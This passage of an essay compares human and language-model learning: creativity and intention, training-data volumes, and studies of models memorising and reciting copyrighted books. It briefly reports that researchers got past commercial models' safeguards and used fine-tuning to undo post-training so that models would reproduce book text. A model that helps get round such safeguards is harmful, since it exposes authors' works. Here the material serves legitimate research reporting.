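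and this is smallest when the model gives "door" a probability of 0.7 and "letter" 0.3. Training therefore teaches the model the whole spread of choices, including the rarer one, and sampling will produce "letter" three times in ten.

Prose can also become bland after a model has learned from human writing. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "door" from 0.70 to about 0.84, and a long run of such choices makes prose predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) attributes much of the blandness to post-training, in which models learn from people's ratings to prefer typical phrasing. This supports Chiang's complaint about the prose but not his explanation of it. If post-training is the cause, developers could make models less bland without giving them life experience to write about.

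Counting a writer's choices leaves out the reasons for them. A novelist may cut a joke from chapter two because a character will die in chapter nine. A model's probabilities also depend on its context, and if that includes an outline with the death in it, the joke may become less likely. The critic will say that the model doesn't care whether the death hurts, which may be true. But Chiang counts choices that writers make "consciously or unconsciously", and a writer may be able to say only that an unconscious choice felt right.

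Chiang also answers the learning analogy, arguing that a model can't learn from books as a writer does because it doesn't use language. In his view, using language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone, whereas a dog can communicate that happiness without words. Even if he is right, his point concerns writing, and the learning analogy is mainly about reading. Someone who reads novels all their life and never writes a line has still learned from them. Chiang's point would count against the analogy only if an intention to communicate changed what a person takes from a book. It plausibly does for a writer who reads to find out how something is done, as García Márquez did with Kafka, but Chiang doesn't argue this.

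Chiang's argument works much better against the claim that human and model writing are alike in value. An apology matters because the person who did the wrong means it, even if many people have used the same words before. Chiang thinks art is similar, and that a work can be valuable without being utterly unlike earlier ones. He therefore doesn't need to show that human writers are more original than models. Even if both composed in exactly the same way, a sincere apology would still be worth more than a generated one.

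How much it matters whether anyone meant something by a work depends on the kind of work. A proof is equally good whoever found it, so AI's mathematical discoveries lose nothing if no one meant anything by them. A love poem loses a lot, and a thriller is somewhere in between, though many readers would probably be satisfied if it was gripping.

Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that Chiang claims not only that AI's output often lacks value but that it can never be art. Similar verdicts have been wrong before. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) condemns image generators for exploiting artists' labour, but it warns against arguing that their output isn't art, because critics said nearly the same about photography. One of them wrote in 1865 that a labour of love needs "something beyond mere mechanism". Chiang answers that photographers turned out to have a vast number of choices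 to make. His view had not softened by 2025, when he said in an interview with the Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, that he finds it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work.

### Intention and consciousness

Some philosophers, including Berys Gaut, argue that a creator must act on purpose, and most of them mean a conscious purpose. Gaut imagines a person who knocks over some paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The person hasn't been creative, because the result was pure luck.

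Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, think this conclusion goes too far, because a result can be unintended without being accidental. They use a comparison from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the resulting harmony is not accidental. In his view, training tunes a model, and genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young, whose songs can come from his subconscious without being accidental.

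Pearson and colleagues add that a single good result is not enough, since it might be a fluke. A creative system must be able to keep producing new and valuable things, and must not do so at random. They regard a stated intention as good evidence of this ability in people, but only as one kind of evidence among several. They also point out that artists often cannot explain how they came to make a work, so a strict demand for conscious intention would disqualify much human art.

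They support their case with counts of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news, which have risen steeply. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because some people who use the phrase may be denying that creative AI exists. The argument about ability doesn't depend on these counts. If that argument succeeds, a model can be creative without intending anything, but it may still not create as people do, because two makers can exercise the same ability by different means.

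In *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, Silk (2025) goes further and suggests that whether something is creative depends on what people see in the work. Pearson and colleagues reject definitions that look only at the product, using the example of spilled paint that makes a lovely painting. People still don't call it creative once they hear how it was made.

A critic might drop the argument from intention and argue from consciousness instead. Most people in the United States don't believe that AI is conscious, according to a 2025 survey that Pearson and colleagues cite, and Silk thinks there are very good reasons to agree with them. Langland-Hassan asks how anybody knows. Scientific theories of consciousness differ on this. On the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many specialised processes gain access to it at once, and Niazi considers this fairly easy to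 build into current kinds of AI. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The computation needed to work out that amount grows exponentially with the size of the system, so in practice nobody can calculate it for a large model.

Whether consciousness matters when comparing how humans and language models create depends on what it contributes to the work. If songs can come from the subconscious, consciousness doesn't supervise every step. It may still supply material, since a writer who has been afraid can check a sentence about fear against the memory. People who lack one kind of experience offer a partial test of this idea, and the colour concepts of people born with little sight suggest that language can make up for much of what is missing. But these people can draw on every other kind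 of experience, so they are poor evidence about a creator that has none.

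## How much each takes in

Critics of the learning analogy often start with how many words people and models take in, because words are easier to count than experience is to measure. *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, an article from the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's objection that a person can read "maybe a few books at a time and maybe remember some of them", while AI companies have scraped up everything they could. He is right about the quantities, but it is much less clear what follows from them.

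### Words heard and read

How much language a child hears depends heavily on the household. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper limit at about a million words a month, counting what everyone around the child says, and a lower limit at about 100,000. That comes to between 6 and 60 million words by age five.

Recordings support this range. *Growing Up in a Digital World* used software to count the adult words around 84 two-year-olds. The average was 17,267 words a day, or about half a million a month. Homes ranged from 4,228 to 34,418 words a day, close to Frank's two limits.

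Only some of this talk is meant for the child. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon heard about 16 minutes of surrounding speech an hour but only about four minutes of speech meant for them. Nearly half of those four minutes came from other children. Studies of two other small-scale societies found that children heard between three and four minutes an hour of speech meant for them.

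Reading two or three long books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year to what a teenager takes in. Frank roughly estimates that a well-read twenty-year-old has heard and read at most 400 million words. Someone who reads an 80,000-word book every week for 60 years will get through 3,120 books, or about 250 million words.

### The totals for models

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to finish. The total is about 45,000 times what someone who reads a book a week gets through in 60 years.

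Developers have since used much more than this. The model card for *LongCat-2.0*, a Chinese model from June 2026, gives more than 35 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Some use less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion tokens, and Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* gives 17 trillion, which the model processed in 33 days. The table repeats the calculation for each, with the last two columns rounded to the nearest 5,000.

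| Model | Tokens | Words, roughly | Years of non-stop reading | Multiple of the book-a-week reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 85,000 | 45,000 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 13 trillion | 95,000 | 50,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 25 trillion | 190,000 | 100,000 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 35 trillion | 26 trillion | 200,000 | 105,000 |

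Counting speech narrows the gap a little. A person who heard a million words a month for 70 years, on top of reading the weekly book, would take in about 1.1 billion words. LongCat-2.0's total would still be about 24,000 times larger.

The conversion from tokens to words is rough because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers the team compared. Much of the text also isn't human writing. Arcee AI's total includes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which programs generated for training. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the roughly 21.5 terabytes of data that *K2-Horizon* lists, and most of the rest is mathematics, code, and material on reasoning, planning and games. But even if only a tenth of LongCat-2.0's training data were human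 prose, the book-a-week reader would need about 10,000 lifetimes to read that much.

Larger totals may well exist. In their filings under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta disclose only that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the same band includes an open model with just three billion weights. Developers of open models are more forthcoming about size, but not about content. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models and found that 37 met their standard for disclosing the size of the training data, but only three met it for the mix of subject areas. For most models, outsiders can't tell what share of the training text is novels.

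### What the gap shows about learning

Frank estimated that language models take in between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people do. In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, he said the factor was sometimes as much as a million. Yet a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Children are evidently far more efficient learners of language than current models.

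Needing more text doesn't prove that language models learn in a different way from people. A pupil who needs a hundred examples where a classmate needs one may be learning in the same way, but less efficiently. Developers also collect trillions of tokens to teach a model more than grammar. Much of that text gives it knowledge that no single person has, such as the tax law of dozens of countries. A fair test would give both learners the same amount of language and then the same tasks.

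The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits how much text entrants can use to train a language model. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two aims as making training cheaper and making experiments on models more informative about people. The current rules, set out by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), allow at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. A child in a very talkative home hears 100 million words in a little over eight years.

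The organisers supply a collection of texts that entrants can use or replace. Its largest parts are 28.4 million words of speech to children, 25.5 million of children's stories, 21.8 million of film subtitles and 15.3 million of *Simple English Wikipedia*. Researchers found racist and sexualised material in the collection, and the organisers have released a cleaned version. Since 2025 they have limited entrants to about ten passes over the data, because they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

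The main grammar test presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the other tests, which cover knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Two of them compare models with people. One checks whether people read more slowly at words to which the model gives a low probability, and the other checks whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do.

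*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, as of 6 May 2026, the best grammar scores in the competition's three languages were 80.75 per cent in English, 81.70 in Dutch and 78.60 in Chinese. The Dutch and Chinese models were trained on only 50 million words each. These are respectable results for so little text, but the best English model still got about one pair in five wrong.

A later entry in the multilingual category, described in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), scored 11 points above its baseline and was in first place when submitted. It achieved this partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text, much as a parent simplifies a story for a child. But the word limit doesn't count the enormous amount of text that model was trained on, so the result is weaker evidence that a hundred million words are enough.

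Small models fall furthest short in learning a new task from a few examples or instructions in a prompt. Frank wrote in 2023 that models with human-sized training data could not do this at all, and Choshen and colleagues still describe it as a hard, open problem. The child with the board game has this ability.

One possible explanation is that children get better data, since adults speak to them slowly, simply and about things in view. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* that such speech had no special value for training models, and concluded that children probably learn more from the data they get. This is only indirect evidence about children, because speech with no special value for training a model might still be very useful to a child who can see what the speaker is pointing at.

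### The senses

Defenders of the learning analogy can reply that people learn from more than words, and that counting everything they take in closes the gap and even reverses it. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of sights, sounds and touch by the age of five. Stored as ordinary high-definition video, at about a megabyte a second, that would fill some 80 terabytes, nearly four times the data that *K2-Horizon* lists.

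Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. Most of those 80 terabytes would show the same few rooms. People born blind also learn to speak fluently, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes children efficient learners.

Experiments on models have so far provided little support for the reply. In the 2025 BabyLM competition, entrants could train models on images with captions, and none of those models beat the organisers' baselines. Entrants could also have a small model learn from a larger model's feedback, as a child learns from a parent, and none of those models beat the best text-only entries. But captioned images are a poor substitute for what a child experiences at home. Wai Keen Vong, who led a study that trained a model on recordings from a camera on a child's head, told Scientific American that the gap could narrow dramatically with the right kind of data.

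What children do with their senses may matter most. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* describes a framework in which children's advantage comes from how they learn, not how much information they receive. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Caroline Rowland, one of the researchers behind the framework, explains that children seek out experiences by crawling towards toys or pointing at things. In pretraining, by contrast, a program feeds the model text in an order the model doesn't choose. The framework synthesizes existing research and doesn't test the claim directly, but it does identify a difference in how children and models learn.

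The reply from the senses therefore weakens the learning analogy. It may account for the whole difference in quantity, but only if people learn language largely from things that aren't language. It also doesn't explain why a novelist needs far fewer books than a model does, so anyone who says that models learn from books just as novelists do still has to account for that difference.

### Evolution

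Another reply is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Some psychologists think infants are born with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events, while others think the brain's structure lets infants acquire one very quickly. A new model starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining has to provide what a child gets from both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

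This is plausible, but nobody can convert evolution into a number of words and add it to the human side. The size of the genome does limit how much evolution could have passed on through the genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, and that has to cover the whole body as well as the brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, about a thousand times as much as the genome can hold.

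Evolution can therefore give people a good way to learn, but very little of what they learn. It could explain most of a child's efficiency with language, but it can't explain anything García Márquez knew about Kafka, because genes don't carry the contents of books.

The reply supports the learning analogy better when it focuses on adults rather than children. García Márquez had heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words before he opened *The Metamorphosis*, and they enabled him to take in the story at once. A trained model can also take in a story at once if a user pastes it into a prompt. The many-thousandfold gap is in how much each takes in while learning a language and a world from scratch, and we can infer little from it about how an experienced reader and a trained model each respond to one more story.

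### Three meanings of scale

"Scale" can mean the amount a learner takes in, the share of it that comes from any one source, or the amount the learner produces. Critics often don't distinguish between these. Copyright Alliance, for example, quotes Gordon-Levitt on how much AI companies have scraped and then Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, on how much a single AI can produce, and both men conclude that no human could do the same.

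How much people and models take in is some evidence of whether they learn alike, because it indicates how efficiently each learns. The strength of that evidence depends on the experiments that train models on about as many words as a child encounters. If a model trained on 100 million words could do everything a ten-year-old can, the trillions of tokens used in commercial training would reflect what developers wanted rather than how models have to learn.

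The more a reader or model takes in, the smaller the share that comes from any one source. An 80,000-word novel comes to about 107,000 tokens. If it appears once, it makes up one part in 77 million of A.X K2's training data and one part in 330 million of LongCat-2.0's. For the book-a-week reader, it is one part in 3,120. A critic who stresses how much a model has read therefore weakens any one novelist's claim to have supplied much of it, although novelists as a group may still have supplied a good deal.

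A small share doesn't always mean a small influence. A famous passage may appear in the training data many times, which makes the model more likely to memorise it, and most of a model's information about an obscure village may come from a single local history. People are also influenced far more by some works than by others. One sentence of Kafka, a tiny share of everything García Márquez had read, changed what he thought fiction could do. Whether a single work can affect a model that way during training bears on how similarly models and people learn, but we can't determine it from the work's share of the training data.

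The gap in output can be as large as the gap in intake. One version of Trinity Large handled about 3.37 trillion tokens in two months on a single platform, according to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*. That figure probably includes what users typed as well as what the model wrote. But even if the model wrote only one per cent of those tokens, it produced about 25 billion words, more than a thousand novelists would write in 60 years at a thousand words a day each.

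Output on this scale matters a great deal to authors who have to compete with it, but it doesn't affect whether models and human creators use a similar process. A thousand copies of a novelist would produce a thousand times as many books, but each copy would still write exactly as the original did.

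## How much text a model keeps word for word

A model can keep a novel word for word even when the novel is a tiny share of its training data. The parties in many of the copyright lawsuits dispute how often this happens. Authors describe language models as giant copying machines that store their books, and developers reply that a model holds only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, think both sides oversimplify. They tested 14 models on 200 books and found that the amount a model had kept of a book ranged from almost nothing to all of it.

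How much text a model keeps word for word matters to the comparison with human learning because people learn a great deal from books without remembering the wording. If models mostly kept the wording, training would look more like copying books than reading them.

### Stored text and reproduced text

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store it in a form from which the model could reproduce it. Extraction is getting the model to output the stored passage. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A passage can be extracted only if the model has memorised it, but a model may also have memorised passages that nobody has found a way to extract.

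Researchers can't look up a book in a model's weights, so they usually infer that the model has stored a passage when it outputs that passage. Cooper and colleagues quote a remark that a model is "not a magical portal" to a parallel universe, so the text must have been inside it. But this inference fails if the text could have come from somewhere else. Cooper describes a chatbot repeating the first line of a Harry Potter novel because the user has just typed it and asked for it back. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, add that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. A convincing test has to rule out both the prompt and the model's general competence as the source.

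### Fifty tokens in a row

Tests for memorization rely mostly on the length of a match to rule out coincidence. In the usual test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, about 37 words. Shorter matches are weak evidence, because a writer who has never seen a particular novel may still write "two cups on the table", to use Cooper's example. The test can also miss real cases. Kafka's opening sentence has only about twenty words in English, so a model could recite it perfectly without passing.

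The test is also harder than it looks. The probability that a model will output a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn. If all 50 tokens have the same probability, the results are as follows:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 60% | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.5% | about 200 |
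| 0.5 | practically zero | about 1,100 trillion |

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 is predicting extremely well, yet it reproduces a 37-word passage (about 50 tokens) only about once in 200 tries. To reproduce the passage reliably, it has to be almost certain of nearly every token. If the passage is original prose, that certainty almost always means the model has memorised it.

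To measure these probabilities without trillions of tries, a program feeds the model the real passage once, as in pretraining, and records the probability of each correct token. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

To check that once in a thousand was not too lenient a standard, the researchers also tried the method on texts that a model could not have memorised, a test known as a negative control. One was a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages had odds of about one in 10 quadrillion.

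Another control used Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole in-copyright books. Given passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced text in only four small areas of the book. These contained famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. A chance match is therefore very unlikely to meet the threshold for memorization.

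### Two hundred books

The main experiments used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. Cooper and his co-authors picked 100 books at random and chose another 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved the 100-token test through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated how much of each book lay within at least one extracted passage.

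Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions, as these figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* show. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The last three columns give the share of the book that the model reproduces in 50-token pieces with at least the stated probability.

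| Model | Book | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

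(The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of weights.)

Averages conceal this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Both figures are accurate, so in court a developer and Orwell's publisher could each quote the one that helps their case.

A low score doesn't prove that a model has stored little of a book. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at a time, they could extract about 12.5 per cent of the novel. With 800 tokens, they could extract nearly 80 per cent. Equally long prompts extracted nothing new from the 2025 novel, so the longer prompts did not simply make text easier to guess. But the researchers could not extract some stretches of other books, including the one by Coates, at any prompt length they tried.

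Extracting a book in pieces like this requires a copy of the book, because the prompts come from it. The researchers therefore also tried to get *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B in one go. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line, and had it continue from its own output, using a procedure that looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. The only other help they gave was to insert a chapter heading wherever the model would have stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

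Cooper and his co-authors call this an extreme case. It still refutes the claim that models hold only general patterns, because general knowledge of English or of boarding-school stories would not produce 300 pages of a particular novel.

### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the weights private and add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four such models in August and September 2025. (This Ahmed is not the psychologist who tested recall training.) The researchers chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the results are weak evidence about the average book.

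They couldn't see the probabilities inside these models, so they compared the models' output with the books. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the same order. The usual minimum is 37 words, so this test is far stricter. By this measure they recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. For four of the books, the table gives the length in words of the longest passage they recovered.

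| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts, across all four models, recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, but even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4 per cent of *Harry Potter* that GPT-4.1 produced was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced was about 3,700.

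None of the models could begin reproducing *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance. They also failed on a novel from July 2025, which Ahmed and colleagues included as a negative control because it came out after the models' training data ended.

These figures are not a ranking of how much each model memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the test doesn't show whether it had stored the rest. In some cases the researchers had to get past safeguards, so the results are evidence of what the models contained, not of what an ordinary user would have seen.

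GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones*, but it continued the story in its own words, with Ser Waymar facing the Others in the snow as he does in the book. Tests for word-for-word copying don't measure memory of plot and characters, which is mostly what a reader would claim to remember of a novel.

### The dispute over five-word matches

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books. They first fine-tuned each model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave it summaries of 300 to 500-word excerpts from a book that was not among the examples, and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt.

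The researchers did this for 81 books. Some of the fine-tuned models had trained on other books by the same author as the test book. Others had trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and the researchers tested them on books by 32 other authors. The main percentage is the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any attempt.

In September 2026 Cooper published a detailed critique of that percentage, arguing that five words are far too few to tell memory from coincidence, especially with so many attempts. If a book has 300 excerpts, the method compares it with 30,000 attempts, or about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. By Cooper's count, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model scored between 20 and 51 per cent even though no attempt matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

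He also objected that the summaries could leak the text. If a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh, a capable model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without remembering any of them. Liu and colleagues discarded matching words that also appeared in the summary in a run of five or more, but that would not catch this example, because the model has rearranged the words.

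Cooper's third objection was that the study had no suitable negative control. The researchers could have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training to see how high the score went. They did fine-tune models on artificial stories, to check whether the task alone would produce high scores, and described the result as near-zero extraction. But GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* in this control. Cooper points out that the same score would count as nearly a fifth of a book in the main experiment, so it can't be treated as almost nothing here.

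Cooper has a stake in this dispute because he co-authored both earlier studies of books, which used stricter measures. But anyone can check his objections against the paper's description of its method.

Liu and colleagues don't appear to have answered him directly. A revised version of their paper doesn't mention his critique, but it includes two tests that are relevant to his objections. In one, they compared each of 30 books with the attempts for unrelated books and found an average score of 11.1 per cent. With the attempts for the right book, the averages were 35.2 per cent for models fine-tuned on the same author and 48.5 per cent for models fine-tuned on a different one, so coincidence explains only part of the scores. This test doesn't address leakage, because a summary of an unrelated book can't leak the names and events of the right one.

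The other test does concern leakage. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the researchers found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the longest matches. But the headline percentage also counts many short matches, which the test leaves out. A trial on books the models had never seen would be much more informative.

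The critique doesn't apply to the long passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction, since nobody could reassemble hundreds of words in exact order from a summary. One fine-tuned model reproduced more than 460 consecutive words in a single attempt, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced over 400 from an essay by Joan Didion. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation.

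The figure of 85 to 90 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much of a book a model has memorised. It may be roughly right for a few books, but the method can't establish that. Even if the figure were right, it would not mean that anyone had recovered a readable copy, because the matches are fragments scattered among thousands of pages of other text, and putting them in order would require the book itself.

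### Why some texts stay and most do not

Repetition is the best-supported explanation for memorisation. Duan, Khona and colleagues report that earlier research identified two main drivers, repetition and the complexity of the text. A single appearance changes the weights only slightly, and training on other texts may undo the change. If the same words recur in new editions, pirated copies, reviews and lists of quotations, each appearance pushes the weights in the same direction.

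The seven largest models that Cooper and his co-authors tested came from several companies, and most had memorised little of *Beloved*. But all seven had memorised the same passages in two places, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. Liu and colleagues likewise found that books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.70). These scores are unreliable as percentages, but it is hard to see why coincidence or leakage would favour popular books so strongly.

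Morris and colleagues looked at what happens without repetition. They trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates, in sequences of 64 tokens. When the training set was very small, a model could complete every sequence from its first half. As the set grew, its success rate fell until it was no better with sequences from its training data than with ones it had never seen. It could still complete a few, but only because they were easy to guess. (These completions were 32 tokens long, which is a good reason for the usual test to demand 50.)

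A model's size also affects how much it memorises. Llama 3.1 70B generally memorised much more than Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many weights. But models of similar size can differ greatly. With the standard test, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 5.8 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 per cent from DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of about the same size. Developers' choices, such as whether to remove duplicates before training, evidently affect memorisation, but researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another.

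Developers can't easily remove a passage once a model has memorised it. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found in a controlled experiment that memorised passages of natural-sounding text become entangled with the model's general ability to use language. The same weights can hold both the memorised passages and the ability to write new ones, which suggests that memorisation is connected to how models learn.

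Post-training can make stored text harder to extract without deleting it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B scored 92.0 per cent before post-training and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent afterwards, and fine-tuning then raised the score to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. These are the same disputed scores, so the exact levels mean little, and some of the recovery may be leakage. Still, when a model stops reproducing a book, that doesn't show developers that it has lost the text.

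### How much a model has room for

There is also a limit to how much text a model could store even if its developers wanted it to. Morris and colleagues estimated the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The researchers drew the tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which means that each one carries 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 carries 704. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

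As the number of sequences grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

If the same rate holds for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, like Llama 3.1 70B, the sum is:

70 billion weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 250 billion bits

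250 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

That is one yes-or-no answer for every 60 tokens, or about 45 words, which is far too little to record the words themselves. Suppose that a model's general knowledge of English lets it give each correct token a probability of a quarter. Storing the exact text would then take another two bits per token, so 250 billion bits would cover about 125 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the training data. The model therefore can't hold most of the text word for word, although it clearly holds some of it.

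This extrapolates from very small models. The largest one in the experiment with random data had about 20 million weights, and 70 billion is 3,500 times as many. Other estimates are of the same order, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per weight. But these estimates depend on how long training lasts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models stored 2 bits per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Many texts appear far less often than that in commercial training, which would make 3.6 bits too high.

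Basareh and colleagues think the usual estimates of how much a model can store may be too low. They trained tiny models on random facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that could learn them all. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width the model needed (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grew only logarithmically. If large models behaved like this, they could hold much more than 3.6 bits per weight.

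The conclusion holds whoever is right, because a weight stored as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits of information. Even at that unreachable maximum, 70 billion weights would hold about 0.07 bits per token of training data. Newer models have more room. At 3.6 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights and 33 trillion training tokens, would hold about 0.17 bits per token. That is ten times as much as the Llama model at the same rate, but still far too little to store most of its data.

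Limited capacity may be partly why models learn general patterns at all. Morris and colleagues found that their models stored individual passages until they were full, and only then got better at predicting text they had not seen. Their explanation is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to save space by finding what the passages have in common. This supports the learning analogy, because it suggests that most books only contribute to the general patterns a model learns, much as most reading adds to a person's general knowledge.

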